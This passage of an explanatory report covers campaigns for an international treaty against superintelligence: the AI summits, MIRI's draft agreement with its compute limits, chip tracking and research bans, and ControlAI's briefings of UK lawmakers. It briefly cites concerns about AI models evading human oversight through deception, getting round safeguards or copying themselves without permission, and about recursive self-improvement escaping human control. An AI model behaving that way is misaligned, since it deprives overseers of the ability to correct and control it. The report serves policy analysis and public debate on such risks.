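# How advocates of an AI treaty turned from international summits to draft agreements, parliaments and the United Nations

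## The AI summits as a route to a treaty, and what advocates did next

Since 2023 a loose group of campaigners and researchers has pressed governments for a binding international agreement to stop the development of artificial superintelligence. The term roughly means AI that would greatly exceed human ability across most intellectual tasks. Several leading AI companies have said they want to build it. The campaigners think people could lose control of such a system, which could lead to human extinction.

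Advocates of an AI treaty initially placed much of their hope in the AI summits, intergovernmental meetings held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, Seoul in May 2024, Paris in February 2025 and New Delhi in February 2026. None of the four produced a treaty or negotiations for one. Advocates have meanwhile written draft agreements, lobbied legislators in London and Washington, and appealed to the United Nations. The timing of these efforts does not fit a simple shift away from the summits.

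### What advocates want to ban, and why everywhere

Four organisations matter most here. PauseAI is a volunteer movement that protests and lobbies for a worldwide halt to the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. ControlAI is a non-profit that briefs legislators on the risk of extinction from superintelligence. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is an American research organisation that has worried about superintelligence for more than two decades and now drafts policy. The Future of Life Institute is a non-profit that organises open letters and advises governments on the risks of powerful technologies.

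Advocates do not share one definition of the AI they want to restrict. The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025 and since signed by more than 71,000 people, calls for a ban on developing AI that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks" until scientists broadly agree that the work can proceed safely and the public strongly supports it. MIRI's draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), uses nearly the same test, AI "substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". An earlier private draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), sets the bar lower, at any AI that exceeds human-level performance "in most or all domains".

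The difference between "most" and "all" could matter a good deal. A system that beat every human at mathematics, programming and persuasion but failed some ordinary visual puzzles would be superintelligent on Miotti's wording but arguably not on the other two. Drafters partly avoid this problem by regulating training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Miotti's draft would ban human-level AI and superintelligence by name and, as a rough proxy, any system trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP.

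A national ban would not give advocates what they want, because the leading developers are in different countries and each expects the others to carry on. Scher and colleagues roughly estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China both stopped, without enforcement elsewhere, they think the halt would probably last a couple of years before another developer caught up. These are guesses from late 2025, and the field moves quickly. They cover only the time a rival would need to reach the frontier, and Scher and colleagues admit that nobody knows how far beyond it superintelligence lies.

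PauseAI's *Theory of Change* argues that a politician who fully understands the danger may still refuse to slow domestic firms down, because the company with the best model can charge far more for it and the country that leads gains strategic and economic power. In its treaty proposal, PauseAI (2024) still urged individual countries to pause at once, above all the United States or even just California, but conceded that nobody would hold back for long if competitors did not. PauseAI also sees one way around diplomacy, which is to lobby three companies in the chip supply chain and the governments with power over them. Nvidia designs virtually all the chips used to train AI, the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them, and TSMC depends on machines from the Dutch firm ASML. If any of the three stopped, the whole industry would have to stop.

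### A treaty from a summit

PauseAI wrote on a page that dates from late 2024 that "the only way to achieve a true pause is through a summit." It reasoned that a pause has to be international, that international agreements are treaties, and that governments have to meet in person to negotiate a treaty. Its precedents were the Montreal Protocol of 1987, under which states phased out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and the Stockholm Convention of 2001, which bans or restricts long-lived toxic pollutants such as PCBs and DDT.

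Its 2024 proposal specified the terms of a treaty that every UN member state would sign. Large training runs and the release of new models would need approval from a new agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nobody could train a general system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, without a guarantee that the new system would be safe.

The precedents fit the plan less well than PauseAI suggested. Diplomats negotiated both environmental treaties in talks that the UN Environment Programme convened for that purpose, and the famous conferences came at the end. The AI summits had no mandate to negotiate a treaty. In DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026), Konstantinos Komaitis observes that the earlier summits were not designed to produce binding standards either. Their hosts sought practical results, such as the AI Safety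 Institute that came out of Bletchley.

Others besides PauseAI saw the first summit as an opportunity in 2023. That October, the open letter *Urging an International AI Treaty* called for worldwide limits on training compute, which governments would lower as algorithms improved, and for a commission to monitor compliance. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit* gave separate advice to individual governments. It urged Britain to introduce domestic legislation, arguing that voluntary guidelines could not manage risks on this scale, and urged China to open a dialogue with the United States despite their rivalry. The Institute wanted autonomous weapons left off the agenda because a treaty process for them was already emerging elsewhere.

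### What governments signed

PauseAI could count the Bletchley summit as a partial success, because its main early aim had been to persuade a government to host such a meeting. The British government announced the summit five weeks after the group's first protest, though the timing does not prove that the protest caused it. About 100 people attended the summit. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union endorsed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It also warned of "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intended.

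The governments promised only to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies in their own countries, and meet again in 2024. They accepted that national approaches might differ and recommended "pro-innovation and proportionate" regulation. Advocates could quote the warning for years afterwards, but the promises gave them nothing to hold a government to.

The Seoul summit went further on substance, but this time China signed neither the leaders' declaration nor the ministers' statement. Leaders of ten countries and the EU signed *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), which made safety one of three linked goals, alongside innovation and inclusivity. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU issued a statement with sharper language. They agreed that severe risks could arise from a model's ability or tendency to "evade human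 oversight", whether by deceiving people, getting round safeguards, or copying and adapting itself without permission. They planned to identify thresholds, the levels of risk that would count as severe if developers took no countermeasures, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France.

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a voluntary promise to publish frameworks for managing severe risks. PauseAI had protested on 13 May to get ministers to attend the summit and open treaty talks, but no talks followed.

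By late 2024 PauseAI no longer expected much from the Paris summit. France had postponed the meeting and replaced "Safety" in its title with "Action", and PauseAI had heard that safety would be one of five tracks. PauseAI wrote that a summit leading to the rules it wanted looked "increasingly unlikely", and the Paris summit did not produce them. In the AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), governments commended Bletchley and Seoul, took note of the voluntary commitments from those meetings, and included "safe" in a list of qualities that AI should have. The only risks they named as such were to "information integrity", and they did not mention catastrophic harm, loss of control or the Seoul thresholds.

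About 60 countries signed the declaration, including China, India and France. The United States and Britain refused, giving different official reasons. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, US Vice President JD Vance told delegates that too much regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". The British government complained that the declaration lacked practical clarity on global governance and avoided the harder questions about national security. Downing Street denied that it was following Washington.

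Observers disagreed about what the British refusal meant. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking organisation Full Fact told the BBC that it risked the country's credibility on safety. In *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet thought it might signal a willingness to defend the Bletchley agenda. They were more critical of the rest of the summit, writing that the hosts sidelined the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the scientific evidence by about 100 experts, and gave companies no slot to report on the promises they had made in Seoul. The lack of a slot probably did more damage than any wording in the statement, since voluntary commitments depend on somebody asking about them in public. Shrivastava, in *Paris AI Action Summit*, also judged the meeting a missed opportunity, at which leaders announced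 national projects and failed to reckon with how soon powerful systems might arrive.

The United States and Britain rejoined the endorsers at the New Delhi summit, but the text they endorsed had even less in it. The Indian government's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) has a short section called "Secure and Trusted AI", which endorses security, technical solutions and "industry-led voluntary measures". The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times and never uses "safety" or "risk". One official copy lists 87 countries as endorsers, including the United States, China, Britain and Russia, along with the EU and a UN agricultural fund. Later counts are slightly higher.

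Kratsios (2026), the head of the American delegation, said in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, "We totally reject global governance of AI." Kratsios, who runs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, welcomed the summits' progress from "safety" through "action" to "impact", and complained that too many international forums still kept up "a general atmosphere of fear".

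| Summit | Catastrophe or loss of control in the text | United States | China | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, 2023 | Both | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Evasion of human oversight; "severe risks" | Signed | Did not sign | Signed |
| Paris, 2025 | Neither | Refused | Signed | Refused |
| New Delhi, 2026 | Neither | Signed | Signed | Signed |

Bletchley remains the only summit at which the United States and China both signed a warning about catastrophe. The next summit text they both signed, in New Delhi, contained no such warning. Brookings' *Sovereignty, safety, and scale* (2026) interprets the American signature hopefully, as a sign that the administration might accept voluntary cooperation even while it opposes binding rules. But the United States could sign because the text was not binding, which is little comfort to anyone who wants a prohibition.

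The subject did survive around the edges of the meetings. As Brookings points out, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio presented a new edition of the International AI Safety Report in New Delhi, with material on tests for dangerous capabilities, and the network of national safety institutes still meets. Alanoca and Okolo (2026), in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, were less forgiving. They saw "a clear move away from governance and safety" that ran from Paris to New Delhi, with technology executives on the main stage and the ethics and safety communities in side events. They also give a sense of how the format had swollen, from 100 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 in Paris and a recorded 600,000 in New Delhi. (Brookings' earlier piece has 300,000 for the last of these.)

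*Do AI summits work?* (2026), a paper from the London institute Chatham House, concluded while the New Delhi summit was still under way that "a global treaty on AI is a distant dream." It blamed overcrowding, among other things, and recommended smaller expert or regional meetings whose results governments could take to bigger gatherings later. PauseAI had described something similar, a treaty that a few countries start and others join. But smaller meetings would solve only the overcrowding. Chatham House also thought that no global agreement could make progress without American and Chinese support, and the American government had just explained why it would not support one. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

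### Whether advocates changed course

Advocates have drafted their own AI treaties for as long as there have been AI summits. Miotti, who now leads ControlAI, published a 14-article text in November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit. It already included a ban, a compute limit, a plan to negotiate an enforcement agency, an emergency hotline between leaders and a yearly review conference in Geneva. He drew on an earlier proposal from the same year. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, which also predates the Paris summit, started from the objection that many people find PauseAI's immediate global halt politically unpalatable. A few such proposals therefore existed when MIRI released its much longer draft in November 2025.

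The lobbying of British legislators also began shortly before Paris. ControlAI (2026) counts its results from December 2024, and an outside evaluation, *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?* (2026), gives the same month for its first unsolicited approaches to members of Parliament. The summits may still have had some influence, since France had already taken "Safety" out of the title by then, and people in this small field knew it. But ControlAI gives a different explanation. It argues that most decision-makers had never heard the case that superintelligence could cause extinction, and that no country will accept the burden of preventing it without real conviction. Its theory of change, its account of how its work is supposed to produce a treaty, does not depend on a summit. It runs from informed lawmakers to a coalition of convinced countries, and from there to national bans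 and agreements like those against the spread of nuclear weapons.

Several efforts started after Paris. ControlAI began briefing members of the US Congress and their staff in mid-2025. There was a call at the United Nations that autumn for international "red lines", meaning uses and behaviours of AI that governments would forbid, followed by the Future of Life Institute's statement. The failure in Paris probably doesn't account for all of this. Scher and colleagues, for instance, present MIRI's draft as an answer to a question raised by the Future of Life Institute's statement, which was what a prohibition would look like in practice.

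PauseAI comes closest to a real change of mind about summits, but the change is partial. It had described them as "the only way" to a pause. PauseAI's *India AI Impact Summit 2026* calls them "one of the few places where binding global agreements could take shape". The group still ran an international petition for the New Delhi summit, and an online tool that let people in 13 countries email the officials who shape their government's position. The 13 countries did not include India, China or the United States.

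The demands had also softened and did not include a pause. PauseAI asked the delegates for mandatory independent safety tests before companies release the most powerful systems, international oversight with real enforcement powers, and binding commitments against a regulatory race to the bottom. PauseAI does not seem to have counted on success. It wrote that it would make clear, if the summit achieved nothing, that citizens and scientists had warned their governments, which suggests that the campaign was partly meant to put the warning on record.

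That same month its volunteers trained organisers from several countries in Brussels and held a public conference in the European Parliament, and some went on to meet their own members of that parliament. In London that month, PauseAI and Pull the Plug, a new group that campaigns against the harms AI already causes, marched past the offices of OpenAI and other technology companies. PauseAI's British branch put the turnout at around 300, while Pull the Plug estimated 500. Either turnout was small for a movement that hopes to persuade a prime minister, but much larger than that of the branch's biggest protest a year earlier, which drew fewer than 50 people.

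This national work was consistent with PauseAI's original plan, which was to press politicians at home until they opened treaty negotiations, with a summit as the likely place to start them and sign the treaty. But PauseAI no longer expected the existing series of summits to serve that purpose. It still used what the summits had produced in its domestic campaign. In August 2025 it published an open letter, whose signatories included more than 60 British politicians, accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the company promises that the organisers in Paris had declined to follow up.

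Other advocates wrote treaty texts, which they could do without a host government or a scheduled diplomatic meeting. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for an agreement does not yet exist, but they want negotiators to have a text ready if it ever does.

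## The draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The draft agreement that MIRI published in November 2025 has fifteen articles, a commentary on each, and appendices on how governments might locate the world's AI chips and what steps they might take before signing. Two months earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that calls for a strong treaty against superintelligence. MIRI's *New Report*, the post that announced the draft, describes the draft as an attempt to lay out such an agreement in detail.

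Scher and colleagues took many provisions from arms-control treaties, especially the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) and the Chemical Weapons Convention. They say precedents show that governments can adopt a mechanism, but acknowledge that it may still fail. They also call many of the numbers in the draft guesses, and expect real governments to spread its provisions over several treaties.

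### A coalition run by two countries

Under Article I, each party would promise not to develop superintelligence and to prevent anyone in its territory from doing so. It would also promise to stop work that materially advances toward superintelligence, because nobody knows how far development can go before it becomes dangerous. Parties would have to help, or at least not obstruct, reasonable efforts to stop states outside the agreement. The corresponding article of the NPT only forbids nuclear powers from sharing their weapons or helping others get them.

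The legal definition of superintelligence in Article II differs from the one in the draft's introduction. It covers any AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could not safely test a model against that standard, but they would not need to, because any unauthorised AI development that broke the training limits would count as an attempt to build superintelligence. In practice, enforcement would depend almost entirely on those limits.

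An Executive Council would govern the coalition. Its first members would be the United States and China, and it could act only if both agreed. Under the council, a Coalition Technical Body would coordinate inspections and run the daily work. If waiting posed a security risk, the head of this body could immediately change the compute limits or the boundaries of forbidden research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

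Other countries could join the treaty, and Scher and colleagues expect that the council might admit a few with particular influence over AI development. The council's members could amend the treaty by agreement among themselves and would only have to send the other parties an explanation. The council is small so that it can respond faster, but a country such as France or India would have to sign a treaty that two other countries could rewrite without its consent.

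Taiwan is a special difficulty because TSMC is based there and the island's status is disputed. The draft proposes copying a nuclear arrangement. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, but it considers itself bound by the treaty's principles and admits international inspectors under an agreement with the United States and the International Atomic Energy Agency.

The plan depends on the idea that two frightened superpowers could get other countries to join. Only members could own large clusters of AI chips or the equipment to make the chips, so a country that wanted AI infrastructure would have a reason to join. A country that still refused could face sanctions. Scher and colleagues think this would be enough to draw in other potential developers or to suppress their work. Most people credit the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with slowing the spread of nuclear weapons, although India, Pakistan,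 Israel and North Korea all acquired them. The coalition would need a better record, because its agreement would have failed completely if four states built superintelligence.

### The limits on training

Under the draft, anyone could carry out a training run of up to 10²² FLOP without permission. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would need approval, and parties would ban anything larger. Post-training, meaning further training of an existing model, would have a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP. No government could recall the many powerful models that developers have already released for anyone to download, but this limit would stop people from making large improvements to them.

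To get approval, a developer would have to show the Technical Body its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be at the facility and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only techniques from an approved list. The Technical Body could examine partly trained versions of the model and halt the run. It could also exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP.

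Suppose a company trains a new model on 1,000 H100s for 30 days, or about 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds. The H100 is the Nvidia chip that the draft uses as its unit of computing power. Scher and colleagues assume that each chip does 8-bit arithmetic at half its top speed, or about 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second.

1,000 chips × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ operations per second × 2.59 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP

The run is 2.6 times the size of the largest one the treaty would allow. Its total would pass 10²² FLOP in less than three hours and 10²⁴ FLOP on the twelfth day. The company would have to report the planned total in advance, so the inspectors should refuse the run before it starts. To train for the full 30 days, the company could use at most about 390 chips, and only with the inspectors' consent. If it used all 1,000 chips to improve an older model instead, it would reach the post-training limit after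 28 hours. Each 8-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, so a developer could not lower its total by switching to simpler arithmetic.

These limits are low. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model close to the state of the art in mid-2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. According to MIRI's *Summary*, a shorter account of the agreement from May 2026, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. Scher and colleagues would rather limit a model's abilities than the computation used to train it, but nobody can reliably predict those abilities before training. They therefore chose a limit below the level at which they expect danger, leaving some room for error.

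### Finding and watching the chips

A compute limit is only useful if governments know where the chips are. Article V would require every cluster with more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be kept in a declared facility open to inspection. Private owners could keep their chips and large data centres could stay where they are, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move them into the large centres and use them remotely. Each state would have 120 days to find and register its clusters, and would then update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. Broken chips would still count until they were destroyed under supervision.

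Article VI would extend the monitoring to chip factories, and any factory that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Members could normally sell chips to one another, and the Technical Body would track each sale. The whole council would have to agree to sales of chipmaking equipment, because a country could join, build an industry and then leave. Members normally could not sell to non-members. The supply chain is concentrated enough to make these controls plausible, although Scher and colleagues note that China is developing its own.

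Inspectors would then have to tell whether the chips were training a new model or running an existing one (inference). Article VII lists cameras, power measurements, and rerunning a company's declared computations to check that it described them honestly. Another promising method is to limit the speed of the cables between chips. Training requires much faster connections than inference, so a data centre with slow cables could serve existing models but not train large new ones. If inspectors could not verify what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch them off. Secure monitoring built into the chips might take another two to five years to develop.

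The figures below use the same assumptions about speed as the worked example. The last column shows how easily Scher and colleagues think governments could find a cluster of each size.

| Cluster, in H100s | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Ease of finding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 2.8 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 1.2 days | Probably fairly easy |
| 1,000 | 2.8 hours | 11.7 days | Unclear |
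| 100 | 1.2 days | 117 days | Perhaps quite difficult below this size |
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | Challenging |

A hidden cluster of 100 chips, worth about $3 million at 2025 prices, could therefore exceed the main limit in four months. The limit is deliberately low, which would make such a breach less serious as long as training methods did not improve. A run a hundred times larger would take more than three years even on 1,000 hidden chips.

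The timetable is a bigger problem. Article V would give states 120 days to locate and consolidate every cluster above 16 chips, but the appendix on finding chips allows two years for clusters of between 16 and 100 chips, so most parties would probably be in breach by the fifth month.

### Banning research

Scher and colleagues call restrictions on research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but their draft agreement includes them. They cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the compute needed about sevenfold by itself, or roughly two years of ordinary progress.

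Article VIII would restrict research into better methods for training general-purpose AI, methods for training it across scattered sites, more efficient AI chips, and better ways of making those chips. The Technical Body would decide which projects to monitor and which to ban. Nobody could fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, could continue if it did not advance general abilities.

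Each country would set up an agency to stay in touch with researchers in related fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview scientists, track where they worked, and place auditors in organisations that used to do AI research. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because they estimate that the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. They also suggest incentives, citing a centre set up in 1994 that gave Soviet nuclear scientists peaceful work.

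Their American legal precedent is weaker. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made certain nuclear information secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even in private industry. The courts have still not settled whether this is compatible with free speech, because the government dropped a case in 1979 that might have reached the Supreme Court. A ban on publishing machine-learning methods would cover a far larger field, whose main conferences draw about 70,000 people. Scher and colleagues concede that a few people with ordinary computers could work on an alternative to current methods without being noticed.

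### Violations, outsiders and withdrawal

Any party could ask for an inspection of a suspicious site. If the council approved, the host country would have to open the site within 24 hours. Each country would have to accept up to 20 such inspections a year. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum. The United States and China would keep using their own satellites and spies, and other parties would promise not to interfere.

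But the council can act only by consensus, and Article X makes no exception for a member under suspicion, so China and the United States could each block inspections of their own sites. The council also seems to need consensus to decide whether someone has broken the treaty. A refusal might be enough to persuade the other side that something was wrong, but the formal process would still fail in the case that matters most. The suspicious government would be left with its own intelligence and Article XII.

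Article XII allows "Protective Actions" against any state or group that is trying to build superintelligence or is about to, whether or not it has joined the treaty. Outside emergencies, governments would first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. They could then sabotage the project through cyberattacks, seize chips or bomb the facilities. A single country could decide to do this on "credible evidence", but it would have to publish its reasons, keep the action proportionate and stop once the threat ended. The council would review the action afterwards, and other parties would promise not to retaliate.

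Scher and colleagues think such a threat deters better when it is explicit. They base the threat on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, and cite precedents such as the American and Israeli attacks on Iran's nuclear programme. But a country outside the treaty would not have promised not to retaliate, and if it had nuclear weapons, enforcing the treaty could start a war. Yudkowsky and Soares's readers may accept that risk, since they expect superintelligence to kill everyone. A government that puts the chance of that at a few per cent would have a much harder choice.

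A party could leave the agreement after giving twelve months' notice. During that year it would have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and advanced chipmaking equipment, and after it left, other states could still attack it if it resumed forbidden work. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions. They mention stronger safeguards, including switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips, but leave these out of the draft.

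### How it differs from the 2023 draft

Miotti's 2023 treaty had the same main limit but left most of the arrangements for carrying it out until later. States would report their own hardware, negotiate in good faith over inspections, take suspected violations to the Security Council and settle disputes peacefully. The treaty would take effect soon after any two countries ratified it, and a party could leave with six months' notice and keep its chips.

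The older text was much harsher in one respect, because it would have banned the possession and use of any system above the limit, so members would have had to switch off GPT-4. MIRI's version lets people keep using existing models, which probably makes it more acceptable to the public. MIRI also fixed a technical flaw. Miotti defined FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with numbers that have fewer bits. Taken literally, his limit would have missed much of the training it was meant to stop.

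### What the plan assumes, and what it would cost

Many people who worry about superintelligence would prefer something less drastic, such as licensing AI companies, a joint international project, or a pause of a few years. Scher and colleagues reject these mainly because they think alignment could take decades to solve. They concede that a five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but think it might also be too short. They also would not count on AI systems to do the alignment research, because early systems might not be able to solve the problem and more capable ones might not be safe to use for it.

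They also argue that governments have to stop before anyone trains a dangerous system. Once one exists, controlling training would no longer be enough, and inspectors would have to police how people used finished models, which is far more intrusive. The draft mostly avoids this problem by assuming that the models of August 2025 could not do much to advance AI research by themselves. That assumption looks much weaker at the end of 2026. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), the chief science officer of the AI company Anthropic, treats "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI systems build better AI systems, as something developers must now avoid. A treaty signed today might need the controls on finished models that MIRI hoped to do without.

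Some critics think tracking down old chips is unnecessary because new ones will soon outnumber them. Scher and colleagues reply that the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, however small their share of the total. Others might think the draft too lenient, since a country that keeps its chips could break the treaty and race ahead before anyone stopped it. If governments destroyed the chips and the factories, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. MIRI accepted the shorter warning time so that people could keep using AI.

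The plan would have major drawbacks even if it worked. The world would lose the benefits of more capable AI, perhaps for decades. The United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses. Scher and colleagues concede all of this, as well as the risk that inspections could leak sensitive information. To limit leaks, the draft requires logs of who has seen what and forbids inspectors to carry data away. But Article X would oblige the Technical Body to pass everything it receives to the American and Chinese governments. A European company that applied to train a medium-sized model could therefore expose its methods to two states whose own companies compete with it.

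Governments could also abuse a system that concentrates chips in a few places and tracks scientists. Scher and colleagues answer that the present course is worse, because an aligned superintelligence could give one to ten people unrivalled power. The comparison is fair if superintelligence is close, but if it is far off, people would live under surveillance for decades to prevent a concentration of power that might never have happened.

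### Whether better methods would make the limit obsolete

The most serious technical objection is that a fixed compute limit weakens every year. If efficiency keeps tripling annually, in about two and a half years a single H100 could do what the 16 chips at the registration threshold can do today. An ordinary home computer, which MIRI estimates has between a third and a tenth of an H100's capacity, might get there one or two years later, and no government could put every home computer in a guarded building.

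Miotti proposed reviewing the limit every year and lowering it as methods improved, which would help only until the limit reached ordinary hardware. MIRI's draft allows the same adjustments but also tries to stop the improvements by banning the research behind them. The treaty therefore depends on the research ban, which would be the hardest part for inspectors to verify.

The pace of progress in 2026 has added to the doubts. In November OpenAI published measurements of how well 13 of its models predict unseen text, in this case the company's own computer code. Lower scores on this measure, called log-perplexity, are better. Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the score had fallen by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year since then, about seven times as fast.

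The slope combines better methods with any increase in computing power, so it does not mean that training became more efficient seven times as fast. A cap would stop the increase in computing power. A commenter on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers the unexciting explanation that OpenAI had failed for two years to scale up the first stage of training, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes a METR researcher who attributes a very large part of the acceleration in AI research to gains in efficiency. Broader tests have not shown the same break in the trend. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, METR thinks this may be because models differ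 in how well they use longer outputs.

On either explanation of the OpenAI data, research accumulated inside one company contributed to a sudden jump, which outsiders could not see in these data until nine months after it began. Scher and colleagues worried about this, writing that steady improvement would give governments plenty of warning but a breakthrough might give very little. A treaty that took effect now would also leave developers with the methods of late 2026, so they could train a more capable model with 10²⁴ FLOP than they could when MIRI chose the number. The Technical Body could leave the newest methods off its approved list, but somebody training in secret would ignore the list.

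Some evidence supports MIRI's position. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many new methods bring little benefit to small training runs and much more to large ones. A low cap would then erode more slowly than progress at the frontier suggests. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested the public methods and data of each year from 2019 to 2025 in runs of up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models 3.7 times. Together, these gains amount to a little under a doubling each year, well short of the tripling that MIRI assumed, though the experiments were tiny by commercial standards.

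The same result is a problem for the research ban, because if most of the gains come from data, a ban on clever algorithms would miss them. MIRI's definition of AI methods includes selecting and generating data, so the Technical Body could restrict that work too. It would then have to decide when cleaning up a collection of web pages becomes forbidden research, though people have many innocent reasons to clean up such collections.

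Progress also comes from post-training. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, compared freely downloadable models whose underlying ability to predict text was the same. Newer ones still gained ability about half as fast as the best open models did overall. Ivanov doubts whether this holds for the leading companies, but it suggests that limiting only the first stage of training would leave a lot of progress untouched. MIRI's separate limit on post-training should restrict some of it. Better ways of prompting a finished model involve no training, so the compute limits could not stop them, and the draft relies on periodic tests to detect such gains.

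Negotiators could limit a model's measured results instead of the compute used to train it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's Pachocki (2026) proposed perplexity as a shared basis for safety standards among developers. A limit based on perplexity would not weaken as the first stage of training became more efficient, because it would apply to the outcome. But Kaplan points out that the measure leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. A treaty would also need test material that no government had leaked to its own developers. Perplexity could supplement MIRI's limits, but inspectors can count chips and hours without having to trust a test.

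### What a draft without a government is for

No government commissioned this text. Scher and colleagues offer it as an end goal for research and policy and as a starting point for any future negotiators. Campaigners against nuclear weapons also wrote a model convention in 1997 without a promise from any government to adopt it. A finished text may save negotiators months when time is short.

The draft is also useful before then. Supporters can ask anyone who says a ban is impossible which article would fail, and they have to face choices that are easy to miss in a slogan. Many people could sign a call to prohibit superintelligence but disagree over whether one country may bomb another's data centre, or whether a university should need Chinese and American permission for a training run. The commentary sets out several alternatives, such as destroying the chips or halving the registration threshold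 to eight H100s. Readers can also find faults that the drafters missed, such as the conflict between the 120-day deadline and the two-year search.

The appendices describe a slower route. The United States and China would first promise not to start AI-driven cyberattacks on each other's critical infrastructure, and begin to track chips at home. They would then warn each other of large training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most important systems, and only then negotiate limits and test ways of checking them. Scher and colleagues call this a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation, but several of the early steps would be useful even if no ban followed. The two governments could set up a hotline, for example, without agreeing on whether superintelligence would kill everyone.

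Scher and colleagues published the draft in July 2026 in the proceedings of IASEAI, a conference on safe and ethical AI, which gave it some academic standing. Negotiation between governments would be a much bigger step, and MIRI's May summary does not mention any official who has used the text. MIRI responds to the charge of political naivety by arguing that many policies lack support until they suddenly gain it. It thinks governments could change their minds quickly if there were a crisis, if public support surged, or if policymakers came to appreciate the danger.

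## ControlAI's pledge campaign in the UK Parliament

Governments do not yet want a treaty like the one MIRI wrote. ControlAI has tried to persuade politicians to want one, starting in Britain. Its method, set out in *The Direct Institutional Plan*, is to write policies that would stop the development of superintelligence, then tell everyone who matters in a democracy about the danger, including lawmakers, civil servants and journalists, and persuade each of them to take a position on those policies. ControlAI calls the plan simple, even obvious, and invites anyone to copy it.

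The policies include bans on deliberately developing superintelligence and on dangerous abilities such as hacking and automated AI research. Companies would need a licence for advanced development and, before running a system, would have to show that it would not use forbidden abilities. ControlAI worked with parliamentary lawyers to turn its British proposals into a draft bill, which it presented to the prime minister's office.

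### From a cold email to a signature

In Parliament, ControlAI approaches a lawmaker who has never heard of it, gives a briefing in person or online, and asks for a signature on a fixed statement. It then asks the signatory to speak publicly about the danger, and finally to act in Parliament, for example by asking a minister a question or proposing an amendment. *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, by García Martínez, the employee who leads this work, is the fullest account. Between September 2024 and February 2026 she gave 140 first briefings, 14 of them to staff without the politician present. MPs accounted for 42% of the briefings, members of the House of Lords for 35%, and members of the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland for nearly all the rest.

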